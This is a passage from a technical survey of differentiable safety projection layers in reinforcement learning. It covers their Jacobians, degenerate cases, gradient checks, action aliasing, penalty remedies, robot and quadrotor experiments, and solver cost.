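For an incoming gradient of (1, 1), the exact projection gives zero. Unrolling the three steps gives (0.125, 0.125), the correct gradient for the action the solver returned. Putting the unconverged values of u and λ into the KKT system gives about (−0.17, −0.17), which is wrong for both the exact action and the returned one. With implicit differentiation, the solver should therefore run to convergence. Unrolling is reasonable when a solver always runs a few steps that take little compute.

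### The Jacobian of the projection

The linear system becomes much smaller once the inactive constraints are gone. Their multipliers are zero and stay zero under small changes, so both their rows and their multipliers drop out. From here on, let A and b contain only the active constraints. Dividing each remaining row by its positive multiplier leaves, for fixed A,

du + Aᵀdλ = dû

A du = db

Multiplying the first equation by A and substituting the second gives dλ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹(A dû − db). Putting this back into the first equation gives

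du = [I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A] dû + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ db

The matrix in square brackets is the Jacobian of the projection. Computing it requires inverting only AAᵀ, which has one row and one column for each active constraint.

For wall 1, A is the row (1, 1) and AAᵀ = 2. Writing a matrix as a list of its rows, the Jacobian is

[[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

An incoming gradient of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, −0.5), as before, and (1, 1) becomes zero because it is perpendicular to the boundary. If the proposed action moves further past the limit in that direction, the projection brings it back to the same point, so the score does not change. The Jacobian removes the perpendicular part of any gradient and leaves the part along the boundary unchanged.

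*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) derives the same matrix in the form NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions along the active boundaries. For wall 1, N is (1, −1)/√2. The paper also covers curved constraints, where the Jacobian also depends on the curvature. For example, under a speed limit of ‖u‖ ≤ 1, the proposed action (2, 1) has a speed of 2.24. The layer keeps only the part of the gradient tangent to the circle ‖u‖ = 1 and divides it by 2.24.

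Adding wall 2 makes the Jacobian depend on where the proposed action lies:

| Proposed action | Active constraints | Safe action | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | None | (1, 0.5) | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| (2, 0.5) | Wall 2 | (1.2, 0.5) | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] |
| (2, 2) | Wall 1 | (1, 1) | [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]] |
| (2, 1) | Both | (1.2, 0.8) | [[0, 0], [0, 0]] |

In the last row, two independent constraints fix both components of the action. The safe action stays at the corner when the proposed action moves slightly, so the network gets no gradient through û, whatever the critic's gradient. A sizeable region of proposed actions projects to this corner. For example, with û₁ = 2, any û₂ between 0.8 and 1.6 gives the same safe action.

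*Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (Helm, Doerr and colleagues, 2026) uses a projection of this kind to plan production in supply networks. It divides the action's components into three groups, all of which appear in the table. In the second row, wall 2 pins u₁, while u₂ is free. In the third row, the two components compete, because raising û₁ raises u₁ and lowers u₂, each by half as much.

Helm and colleagues also show that this Jacobian never lengthens a vector. This matters for training through a simulator, where the backward pass multiplies the Jacobians of many time steps. With unequal weights, this holds only if the measure of length also uses the weights. If changes in u₂ cost three times as much as changes in u₁, the Jacobian for wall 1 becomes [[0.25, −0.75], [−0.25, 0.75]]. An incoming gradient of (1, 0) now gives (0.25, −0.75), but (1, 1) still gives zero because the weights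 do not change which gradient direction is lost.

### Gradients for the barrier parameters

The second term of the formula, Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹db, is the change in the safe action when a limit moves. For wall 1 it is (0.5, 0.5)db, so loosening the limit by 0.1 adds 0.05 to each component.

The limit depends on the barrier parameter κ. With α(h) = κh and h₁ = 2, the limit is 2κ, so the derivative of the safe action with respect to κ is 2 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 1). This matches the previous section, where raising κ from 0.5 to 1 changed the safe action from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5).

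This is the direction in which the proposed action û receives no gradient. An incoming gradient of (1, 1) gives zero for û and 2 for κ, while (1, −1) passes to û unchanged and gives zero for κ. A trainable κ therefore receives the part of the critic's gradient that is perpendicular to the wall. If both walls are active and share the same κ, the safe action is κ(1.2, 0.8), so its derivative with respect to κ is (1.2, 0.8), even though its Jacobian with respect to û is zero.

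For acceleration commands, the limit for wall 2 was κ₁κ₂h₂ − (κ₁ + κ₂)v₁. Its derivative with respect to κ₁ is κ₂h₂ − v₁, which is 0.2 for the numbers used there. If the approach speed v₁ exceeded κ₂h₂, the derivative would be negative, and raising κ₁ would make the robot brake harder.

Helm and colleagues describe the gradient signal here as "routed rather than lost". In their application, the limit on today's production depends on yesterday's decisions, so the learning algorithm can use the gradient for the limit to adjust those earlier decisions. The same works for the robot if training differentiates through a simulator, since h₁ depends on the robot's position and therefore on its earlier actions. An actor-critic update doesn't use this route because it treats each visited state as given. The route also doesn't exist when the limit is a fixed number, such as a motor's maximum speed.

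### Where the derivative fails

The formulas above hold while the set of active constraints stays the same. *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2025) shows that, while this set is fixed, the solution is a linear function of the QP's parameters plus a constant, provided the parameters enter only q and b. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) lists three conditions that keep the active set fixed under small changes: the objective curves upwards in every direction, the active constraints are linearly independent, and each has a positive multiplier. A projection always meets the first condition but can fail the other two.

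A constraint is weakly active when it holds with equality but has a multiplier of zero. This happens when the network proposes an action exactly on the boundary, such as (1.5, 0.5) with wall 1. The derivative then depends on which way the proposed action moves. The Jacobian is the identity for inward movement, because the safe action moves with the proposed one, and the active-wall Jacobian for outward movement. In the linear system, λ₁ and a₁u⋆ − b₁ are both zero, so K has a row of zeros.

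Gros and colleagues argue that such states can be disregarded because they have measure zero, so a randomly drawn state has zero probability of being one. This argument is weaker in practice because proposed actions aren't random during training, and a penalty on the size of the correction pushes them towards the boundary. Linghu and colleagues report that this condition can fail in portfolio problems, where many holdings sit at their limits, making the linear system singular or nearly singular.

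Actions close to the boundary also cause problems, because small solver errors can then greatly change the gradient. Suppose the true multiplier for wall 1 is close to zero, and the solver returns λ₁ = 0.000001 and an action that exceeds the limit by 0.000002. These values make K singular, and slightly different errors would give a very large gradient of either sign.

AAᵀ has no inverse when the active constraints are linearly dependent. This can happen in OptLayer, which filled its unused rows with copies of existing constraints. If wall 1 appears twice and is active, AAᵀ is [[2, 2], [2, 2]], and the KKT conditions fix only the sum of the two multipliers, at 0.5. As Helm and colleagues note, the Jacobian with respect to the proposed action is still well defined, because any independent subset of the active constraints gives the same answer. A solver can therefore drop the copy. The derivative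 with respect to one copy's limit is not well defined, because tightening that limit moves the safe action and loosening it has no effect.

When the active constraints are nearly dependent, the projection still has a derivative, but it can be very large. For example, if the active constraints are u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2 and u₁ + 1.01u₂ ≤ 2.01, the corner lies at (1, 1). Raising the second limit by 0.001 moves the corner to (0.9, 1.1). The gradient is correct, but a training step of ordinary size could move the action into a region with a different active set, where that gradient no longer applies.

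The gradient jumps when the active set changes, even when every point along the way has a derivative. With wall 1 alone and û = (2, 1), the derivative of the safe action with respect to κ is (1, 1) until κ reaches 1.5. Above 1.5, the proposed action is already safe and the derivative is zero. An optimiser that raises κ past that point gets no gradient from this state to lower it again.

### What solvers return at these points

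Training needs a gradient even where the projection has no derivative. At such points, Zhao and colleagues' layer returns one element of Clarke's generalised Jacobian, the set of limits of nearby Jacobians and all their weighted averages. For a proposed action on the boundary of wall 1, those limits are the identity and the projection's Jacobian when wall 1 is active.

Other layers change the linear solve. Healey and colleagues use an iterative least-squares method, which looks for the values that come closest to satisfying the system and can return an answer even when the matrix is singular. Rojas and colleagues regularise the system when the matrix is nearly singular. Regularising usually means adding a small number ρ to the diagonal of the matrix. With two copies of wall 1, this makes AAᵀ invertible, and the Jacobian for û approaches the correct one as ρ shrinks. Each copy's limit then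 gets a derivative of about (0.25, 0.25), halfway between the values for tightening and loosening it. If both copies depend on the same κ, their contributions add up to the correct total.

Linghu and colleagues warn that such repairs may bias the gradients or make them unstable. They avoid the KKT system by differentiating a smooth penalty problem, which the section on faster solvers covers. The size of the bias depends on the type of regularisation. Adding ρ = 0.01 to AAᵀ for wall 1 turns an incoming gradient of (1, 1) into about (0.005, 0.005), although the problem is nondegenerate there and the exact answer is zero. *Differentiable-by-design Nonlinear Optimization for Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves that its regularisation leaves the derivative unchanged whenever the problem is nondegenerate.

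Interior-point methods can deliberately smooth the gradient. They require the product of each multiplier and its constraint's slack to equal a small positive number μ instead of zero, then shrink μ towards zero. Tracy and Manchester (2024), in *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method*, solve the QP accurately, then raise μ and differentiate at the resulting relaxed solution. The policy still executes the accurate action, and only the gradient comes from the relaxed problem. *A Differentiable Interior-Point Method in Single Precision* (2026) uses the same three stages and notes that a small μ is usually enough when only mild smoothing is needed.

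For wall 1 the effect has a formula. Let e be the amount by which the proposed action exceeds the limit, which is 1 for (2, 1). An incoming gradient of (1, 1) returns with both components equal to ½(1 − e/√(e² + 8μ)):

| Proposed action | Exact | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), inside the limit | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| (1.5, 0.5), on the boundary | Undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (2, 1), outside the limit | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

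The jump from 1 to 0 becomes gradual, and the direction that the exact projection removes gets a small gradient. However, this biases the gradient. With μ = 0.1, it is the gradient of a layer that would return about (1.41, 0.41), whereas the actual layer returns (1.5, 0.5). An interior-point solver that differentiates its own final system smooths the gradient slightly even without the extra stage, because it stops at a small positive μ.

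### Checking the gradients

Sign and transposition errors are easy to make in this derivation, and a finite-difference check catches most of them. The check solves the QP twice, with one input slightly increased and then slightly decreased, and divides the difference between the safe actions by the total change in the input. For wall 1 and û = (2, 1), changing û₁ to 2.01 gives the safe action (1.505, 0.495), and changing it to 1.99 gives (1.495, 0.505). Dividing the difference, (0.01, −0.01), by 0.02 gives (0.5, −0.5), the first column of the Jacobian. The same test with κ = 1.01 and κ = 0.99 gives (1, 1) for the derivative with respect to κ.

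The finite-difference step should be much larger than the solver's error. If the solver is accurate to 0.000001, a step of 0.01 gives a derivative accurate to about 0.0001, while a step of 0.000001 gives noise. Unlike in most finite-difference calculations, a large step doesn't reduce accuracy here as long as the active set stays the same, because the projection is linear in û and b within each region. With both walls and û = (2, 1), û₂ can fall by 0.2 before wall 1 stops being active.

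A finite-difference check that straddles a kink can fail even when the code is correct. At û = (1.5, 0.5), the same test on û₁ gives (0.75, −0.25), the average of the Jacobian columns on the two sides, so a layer that returns either one-sided Jacobian would appear to have a bug. Zhao and colleagues filter out such points before comparing their gradients with finite differences. A safety-layer test can do the same by recording which constraints are active in each perturbed solution and discarding the comparison if the two lists differ.

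A poorly chosen test score can also hide errors. If the score is u₁ + u₂ and wall 1 is active, the correct gradient with respect to û is zero, so a broken backward pass that always returns zero would go undetected. A random incoming gradient avoids this, provided the Jacobian is nonzero at some of the test points.

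## Lost gradient directions and whether to differentiate at all

A safety layer whose gradients pass every finite-difference check can still leave the policy stuck on a poor action. The layer's Jacobian removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to each active constraint, and sometimes the policy can't improve without that part. A more accurate solver doesn't help, because the gradient is already correct. The designer can instead change the training objective, or leave the layer out of the backward pass and treat it as part of the environment.

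### Action aliasing

With wall 1 alone, the layer turns the proposed action (2, 1) into (1.5, 0.5). It does the same to (1.6, 0.6), (3, 2) and every other point on the ray from (1.5, 0.5) in the direction (1, 1). The robot makes the same move and earns the same reward for all these proposals, so it cannot learn from experience which was closest to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

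They define it through the normal cone. For a point u_b on the boundary of a convex safe action set, the cone contains every direction n with nᵀ(u − u_b) ≤ 0 for all safe actions u. Any proposal u_b + ζn with ζ > 0 projects to u_b. To see why, compare its squared distance to an arbitrary safe action:

‖u − u_b − ζn‖² = ‖u − u_b‖² − 2ζnᵀ(u − u_b) + ζ²‖n‖²

The first two terms on the right are never negative, so no safe action is closer than u_b itself, whose squared distance is ζ²‖n‖².

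Because of aliasing, the gradient loses one direction on a flat edge and both directions at the corner (1.2, 0.8). In general, k independent active constraints remove k directions. *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, a 2021 paper on reinforcement learning with action constraints, calls this the zero-gradient issue.

Whether the loss matters depends on where the best action lies. Suppose the critic's estimate is −½‖u − c‖², so c would be the best action if there were no walls. With wall 1 alone and the proposal (2, 1), compare two cases:

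- If c = (2, 2), the best safe action is (1, 1), on the boundary. The critic's gradient at (1.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 1.5), and the layer passes back (−0.5, 0.5). The proposal slides parallel to the wall until it reaches (1.5, 1.5), and the robot executes (1, 1), as it should.
- If c = (0.5, 0.5), the best action is inside the safe set. The critic's gradient is (−1, 0), and the layer again passes back (−0.5, 0.5). The proposal makes the same slide to (1.5, 1.5) and stops there, because what remains of the critic's gradient is perpendicular to the wall. The robot keeps executing (1, 1), which is 0.71 away from the best action.

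The network receives identical gradients all the way along both paths, so it has no means of telling the cases apart.

Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, plot gradient fields for the same two situations. They argue that the boundary case is common in practice. For example, heating a building costs the least when the heating is off, so the best permitted action is usually the least heating that keeps people comfortable. They think that if the best action is generally inside the safe set, a projection is probably unnecessary and differentiating through it may worsen performance.

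A proposal can get stuck at a corner even when the best safe action is on the boundary. With both walls and c = (1, 2), the best safe action is (0.5, 1.5), on wall 1. The proposal (2, 1) projects to the corner (1.2, 0.8), receives no gradient and never moves. A neural network's proposal may still move, because the network shares parameters between states and gradients from other states may change it.

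### The correct policy gradient

Gros and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic policy followed by a projection, the policy gradient is biased unless it includes the projection layer's Jacobian. If the critic's gradient points across a constraint boundary, an algorithm that omits the Jacobian pushes the proposed action further past that boundary. This doesn't improve the action taken in that state, and the parameter changes may make the actions in other states worse.

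Gros and colleagues also warn against projecting the output of Q-learning, which trains only a critic and picks the action with the highest estimated value. They recommend maximising the estimate over the safe actions instead, because the closest safe action is not generally the best one. Suppose the estimate is −½(u₁ − 2)² − 4.5(u₂ − 1)², so an error in u₂ lowers it nine times as much as an equal error in u₁. Its maximum is at (2, 1), and projecting this onto wall 1 gives (1.5, 0.5), with a value of −1.25. Maximising the estimate over the safe actions gives (1.1, 0.9), with a value of −0.45.

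With a stochastic policy, the layer can also leave the executed actions without an ordinary probability density, and the usual policy gradient requires the derivative of the log density. For example, if the policy samples from a normal distribution centred on the boundary of wall 1, half of its samples lie beyond the wall and the layer moves them all onto the line u₁ + u₂ = 2.

The remedy is simple. Let û be the sample the policy drew, u⋆ the action the layer returned, and a(x, u⋆) the advantage, meaning how much better than average that action is. An unbiased gradient is the average of

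a(x, u⋆) ∇ log π(û | x)

with the derivative taken with respect to the network's parameters. The advantage belongs to the executed action, and the probability belongs to the original sample. To prove this, Gros and colleagues replace the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation. The density after the approximation equals the original density times a factor that does not depend on the network's parameters, so this factor drops out of the derivative. They then let the approximation approach the projection.

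*Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) argues more briefly that the projection affects only the return, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased for any deterministic correction, even one that doesn't pick the closest safe action.

Using the executed action in both places would be wrong. If the mean is (1.5, 0.5) and the policy samples (2, 1), the executed action equals the mean, so the derivative with respect to the mean is zero instead of pointing towards (2, 1). This may partly explain why OptLayer failed to reach its target reward when the update used only the safe action.

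The formula also requires that the layer not depend on the parameters being trained. If the network also outputs a barrier parameter κ, the formula omits κ's effect on the executed action. Sampling κ as an extra component of the proposal would include that effect.

### In the policy or in the environment

Neither the formula for stochastic policies nor its proof requires a derivative of the projection. This suggests treating the layer as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm uses only the action it proposed and the reward it received. Markgraf and colleagues compared this arrangement with making the layer part of the policy.

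They first prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value function. In each, a state leads to a proposal, the proposal to a safe action, and the safe action to a reward and a new state. The arrangements differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. Any policy for the filtered environment therefore corresponds to a safe policy with the same value. The converse holds because every safe action projects to itself.

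Alongside their theorem on perfect filters, Oh and colleagues note that the filtered environment is itself an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so any algorithm guaranteed to converge on such problems keeps that guarantee. Their filter may replace an unsafe action with any safe one.

For one family of algorithms the two arrangements are the same in practice too. These algorithms use a stochastic policy, a critic v(x) that values states only, and the generalised advantage estimate. This estimate combines the one-step surprises

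δₜ = rₜ + γv(xₜ₊₁) − v(xₜ)

where r is the reward and γ discounts later rewards, into a weighted sum δₜ + γηδₜ₊₁ + (γη)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with η between 0 and 1. No action appears in it. The gradient multiplies the estimate by ∇ log π(û | x), which uses the original sample in both arrangements. Starting from the same parameters and the same random samples, every update is therefore identical. Differentiating the QP would add nothing.

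Aliasing still remains when actions are sampled. Suppose the policy's mean is stuck at (1.5, 1.5), which is 0.71 beyond wall 1, while the best action is inside the safe set. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in each component, about 8% of samples land inside the set and show that slower actions earn more, but practically none do if it is 0.1.

### Flat critics and missing directions

Deterministic policies need a critic that estimates the value of actions, and the safety layer's placement determines where gradient directions are lost. If the layer is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only safe actions, and the lost directions are missing from the layer's Jacobian, which Markgraf and colleagues describe as rank-deficient. If the layer is part of the environment, the critic evaluates the proposed actions themselves. All proposals in one normal cone lead to the same return, so an accurate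 critic is flat across the cone.

With perfect critics, neither arrangement has an advantage. The value of a proposal is q(x, u⋆), and by the chain rule its gradient is the safe-action critic's gradient times the layer's Jacobian. A real critic is a neural network fitted to limited data, and it may not reproduce the sharp bend at the boundary. If values rise towards the interior, a smooth fit can keep some of that slope outside the boundary, which helps pull the proposal back. The Jacobian has no such fitting error, so a gradient computed through the layer still lacks that direction.

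Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a critic for a single state and then updating a single action 50 times. In a quadrotor state where the best action was safe, neither the version that treated the layer as part of the environment nor the version that differentiated through it reached that action. In a navigation state where the unconstrained best action was unsafe, the environment version ended on a proposal that projects to the best safe action, while the version that differentiated through the layer got stuck at a corner.

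A third arrangement incorrectly combines the other two by training the critic on safe actions but updating the actor with the critic's gradient at the unsafe proposal. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that the critic was never trained on such proposals, so its gradient there has no clear meaning.

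### Penalties on the correction

The usual remedies charge the policy for the distance between the proposed and executed actions. They differ in where the charge enters.

**A reward penalty** suits the environment version. Each reward becomes

r − w‖û − u⋆‖²

where w is a weight chosen by the designer. The critic is no longer flat, because a proposal further beyond the wall now earns less. It also learns the long-term effect: an action that leads to many later corrections has a lower value.

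**An added policy loss** suits the version that differentiates through the layer. A reward penalty would not help there, since the missing directions are in the Jacobian. Chen and colleagues therefore add the same squared distance directly to the quantity that the actor minimises:

−q(x, u⋆) + w‖û − u⋆‖²

The gradient of the second term with respect to û is 2w(û − u⋆), which points straight out of the safe set, so minimising the term pulls the proposal back towards the boundary. In the example with c = (0.5, 0.5), the proposal moves from (1.5, 1.5) towards (1, 1). With w = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so in exact arithmetic the proposal never crosses the boundary. In a real network, noise or updates from other states may move it across, and then the ordinary gradient applies.

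**A penalty critic** is the proposal of Markgraf and colleagues for the version that differentiates through the layer. It is a second critic, q_pen(x, û), trained to predict the discounted sum of future penalties. Its target after each step is

w‖û − u⋆‖² + γq_pen(x′, û′)

where x′ and û′ are the next state and proposal. The actor's update subtracts the gradient of q_pen, which reaches the proposal without passing through the projection:

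[∇q(x, u⋆) · ∂u⋆/∂û − ∇q_pen(x, û)] · ∂û/∂θ

If γ were zero, a perfect penalty critic would give the same gradient as the added loss. With γ above zero, the critic also includes penalties for corrections at later steps. Driving at the wall as fast as permitted brings the robot closer to it and tightens the next limit, so the same proposal then needs a larger correction. The penalty critic can therefore push the action into the interior of the permitted set, while the added loss only pushes it to the boundary.

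### When the best action is on the boundary

In principle, none of these penalties changes the best achievable return, because a policy that directly proposes the best safe action needs no correction and incurs no penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument for the reward penalty but note that, in practice, the penalty's weight affects the behaviour and does not guarantee safe proposals.

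Exploration noise is one reason. Take the robot 3 metres from a wall, with a speed limit of 3 metres per second, and suppose the reward is simply the executed speed. The policy samples its proposal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Looking at this one step only, the best settings are:

| Penalty | Best mean proposal | Average executed speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | As high as possible | 3.00 |
| On each sample, w = 1 | 3.05 | 2.83 |
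| On each sample, w = 10 | 2.50 | 2.46 |
| On the mean only, w = 10 | 3.02 | 2.81 |

A heavy reward penalty moves the policy away from the limit, because otherwise too many samples would exceed it. For stochastic policies, the added loss penalises the mean, which leaves the mean at or slightly above the limit. With less noise, all the penalised versions come closer to 3. Moving away from the limit also helps when the best action is well inside the safe set, because the policy has to move inward anyway.

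### Experiments on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested the arrangements on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, steering a point around three obstacles to a goal, and controlling a building's battery and heat pump. Safety and performance mostly agree in the two balancing tasks, because the target state is in the middle of the safe set. They conflict in the navigation task, because at least one obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, and some of the time in the building task.

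The deterministic algorithm was TD3, a widely used actor-critic method. Each version had seven training runs, each evaluated on ten random seeds. Each remedy was tried with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives mean returns, using the best weight for each remedy. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

| Task | Environment | Policy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, added loss | Policy, penalty critic |
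|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, differentiating through the layer was slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several training runs failed to converge. Both remedies for the policy version improved it on every task. In statistical tests, at least one of them always matched or beat the environment version with a reward penalty, although that version had the highest mean return on the quadrotor. Of the two remedies, the added loss did better in navigation, where the best action is usually on the boundary, and the penalty critic did better on the other three tasks.

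These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the remedies, because the best of four weights was chosen from the final results. The results also vary widely, with standard deviations of around 20 in navigation. The gains from the policy version required 3 to 12 times the computation time.

The results were sensitive to the weight of the reward penalty. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In navigation, the same weight raised corrections per episode from 84 to 97, so a heavier penalty does not guarantee fewer corrections.

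The stochastic policies were trained with A2C, which uses the generalised advantage estimate. As the theory predicts, the two unmodified versions agree to the last digit on every task. On the pendulum both did very badly, with a return of −177 and 170 corrections per episode. A reward penalty raised the return to −24.6 at best, and an added loss on the policy's mean raised it to −7.1. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty raised the return from −66.1 to −50.3, while the added loss raised it to −58.6. In navigation every remedy made A2C worse, but unmodified A2C still had a better return (−19.5) than any TD3 version. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore matter more than whether to differentiate.

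For the building task, the published figures for the added loss are identical under TD3 and A2C at every weight, including the standard deviations. One of the two columns was probably copied by mistake, so the −13.6 in the table may be wrong.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

An earlier benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues found similar results. It compared methods on simulated robots with several types of action constraint, using TD3 and a stochastic algorithm, SAC. Leaving the projection in the environment performed about as well as specialised methods. Differentiating through the optimisation layer did not beat this simple baseline and could take much longer.

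Chen and colleagues found a benefit from differentiating through the projection. Their policy set the water temperature for a simulated 600-square-metre space in Pittsburgh, which had to stay between 21.9 and 25.5 °C when occupied. The policy first learned to imitate an existing controller, then trained on weather from January to March 2017. Over five random seeds, heating demand averaged 33,271 (standard deviation about 1,900) with gradients through the projection and 36,068 (about 2,200) without them, a reduction of 8%. The predicted share of uncomfortable occupants was slightly higher with the gradients, at 9.7% compared with 9.2%.

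This is consistent with the result that the two arrangements are identical for stochastic policies. Chen and colleagues project the mean, sample around the projected mean, and then project the sample. The network's parameters affect the samples through the first projection, so its Jacobian belongs in the gradient. They do not say whether the version without layer gradients kept the added loss, so some of the improvement may come from that loss.

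### Filtering during training on a real quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the environment arrangement, in which no gradient passes through the filter, on hardware. They trained a stochastic policy with PPO and made three changes to training: filtering every action, penalising the squared correction, and starting each episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. For algorithms like PPO that learn only from the current policy's data, they store the proposed action with the reward for the executed one, consistent with the result of Gros and colleagues.

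In simulation, a drone had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted region, so for part of each lap the best action was on the boundary. Using all three changes together gave the best return, and ordinary training took 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 (out of 250). Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 reduced the return from 214 to 202 but made the commands smoother, cutting their rate of change from 7.5 to 3.0.

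The controllers for the real drone, a small Crazyflie 2.0, also trained in simulation. Each then made five flights with the filter on:

| Training | Return (maximum 375) | Rate of change of commands | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237 | 47.7% |
| No filter, penalty of 1 per violation | 311.7 | 144 | 14.3% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 235 | 11.9% |
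| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 200 | 6.3% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 154 | 2.7% |

Violations still occurred with the filter because its constraints were softened to keep the problem solvable and because the simulation included noise. A correction weight of 1 gave the best return, but ordinary training with a violation penalty came close and produced smoother flight. The stronger argument for filtering here is that it reduces violations during training, which matters most when training on a real machine.

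### Changing the update instead

Other methods replace the projection's gradient. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* separates the policy update from the projection with the Frank–Wolfe method, a way of optimising over a convex set. For each state, the algorithm finds the safe action that lies furthest along the critic's gradient, steps part of the way from the current safe action towards it, and trains the network to output the result.

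If the robot in the wall 1 example, again with c = (0.5, 0.5), cannot reverse, both components of its action must be non-negative. At the stuck proposal (1.5, 1.5), the executed action is (1, 1) and the critic's gradient is (−0.5, −0.5). The safe action furthest in that direction is (0, 0). Moving a tenth of the way there from (1, 1) gives a target of (0.9, 0.9), which is inside the safe set, so the policy is no longer stuck.

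*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) also trains the network towards safe targets. It projects the policy's actions for a whole set of states, freezes the results, and takes several gradient steps towards them. The first step has the same gradient as the added loss, because the derivative of ½‖û − u⋆‖² is û − u⋆ whether or not u⋆ is treated as a constant. In later steps, this method keeps its targets fixed, while those in the added loss change with the policy. The paper's analysis treats the method as approximate projected gradient descent, assuming a fixed dataset and convex safe sets.

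A recent alternative keeps the exact projection for execution and uses a softer one for learning. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard constraints in the training path with a penalty of ½β times the squared violation, where each constraint is scaled so that the violation is a distance. For a single active constraint, this leaves a fraction 1/(1 + β) of the overshoot. With β = 4, the proposal (2, 1) becomes (1.6, 0.6) instead of (1.5, 0.5), and backpropagation turns a gradient of (1, 1) into (0.2, 0.2) instead of zero. The policy samples an action around this softened proposal, and the exact QP corrects the sample before the robots execute it. β increases gradually during training.

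They tested this on nine simulated tasks in which three carriers move a shared load. Without any filter, 67.3% of attempts succeeded, but collisions were frequent. The exact filter alone cut collisions by 98.5% but lowered the success rate to 59.3%. Adding the soft projection raised success on all nine tasks, to an average of 67.7%, and reduced the average correction by 85.2%. The policies were decision trees, so neural policies may not benefit as much. Walter and colleagues tested a related regularised projection, along with ray masks, which scale actions towards a safe interior point.

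## What the layer adds to each training step

A trained policy solves one QP per action, but training can require hundreds per network update. Multiplying the number of QPs by the arithmetic in each gives a first estimate of the added time, but this estimate is far too low for small problems because overheads take up most of the time.

### Counting the solves

Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 store past steps and train on a random batch of them at each update. Suppose the batch has 256 samples and the safety layer is part of the policy. Training the critic requires the policy's safe action in each sample's next state, which means solving 256 QPs. Training the actor requires the safe action in each current state, which means solving another 256. An update that trains both therefore requires 512 QPs, and a million such updates require 512 million. TD3 normally trains the actor only on every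 second update, which lowers the average to 384 QPs per update.

At 1 millisecond each, 512 million QPs take almost six days. At 10 microseconds each, they take 85 minutes.

If the layer is part of the environment, the algorithm solves one QP for each action the robot executes, so with one update per step, a million updates need only a million QPs. The difference in the number of QPs probably explains much of the extra computation (3 to 12 times as much) Markgraf and colleagues measured when they made the layer part of the policy.

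Training can still require many QPs when the safety layer is part of the environment. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) describes training a robot with PPO in 4,096 simulated environments at once, where ten steps in each environment take 40,960 projections. Each training iteration took longer with a QP solver than with explicit formulas, and the gap widened as the number of obstacles grew. *CBF-RL* (2025) avoids solvers in such massively parallel simulations by using a single constraint, which a formula can handle.

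### The work in one solve

Most of the solvers in this section are interior-point methods, which drive the product of each multiplier λᵢ and its slack sᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢu towards zero. A typical iteration has four steps:

1. Build the matrix of the linearised KKT conditions and factorise it.
2. Solve for the step that would take all the products straight to zero.
3. Check how far that step could go before a slack or multiplier turned negative, choose a more cautious target accordingly, and solve again with the same factors.
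4. Move along the new step, stopping before any slack or multiplier reaches zero.

A solve usually takes from a few to a few dozen iterations. Factorisation dominates the arithmetic when the matrix is large, because its work grows with the cube of the matrix's size.

That size depends on which unknowns the solver eliminates first. Amos and Kolter's solver, qpth, reduces each iteration to a matrix with one row per inequality. A solver can instead eliminate the slacks and multipliers, which leaves one row per action component. For a projection, this matrix is

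M = I + Σ (λᵢ/sᵢ) aᵢᵀaᵢ

In the two-wall example, the rows aᵢ are (1, 1) and (1, 0). If every slack and multiplier equals 1 at some iteration, then

M = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + [[1, 0], [0, 0]] = [[3, 1], [1, 2]]

A third wall would add another term to M, but M would still be two by two. This suits safety layers, which often have few action components and many constraints. For the quadrotor layer with four components and 312 inequalities, building and factorising M takes fewer than 10,000 operations, compared with about 30 million to factorise a matrix with one row per inequality.

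### Small problems

For a layer with 2 action components and 30 constraints, a factorisation takes about 27,000 operations, even with the less efficient 30-by-30 matrix. Twenty iterations on each of 512 QPs take about 276 million operations. A GPU that performs a trillion operations per second, a modest rate, could do this in 0.3 milliseconds, and a million updates would take about five minutes.

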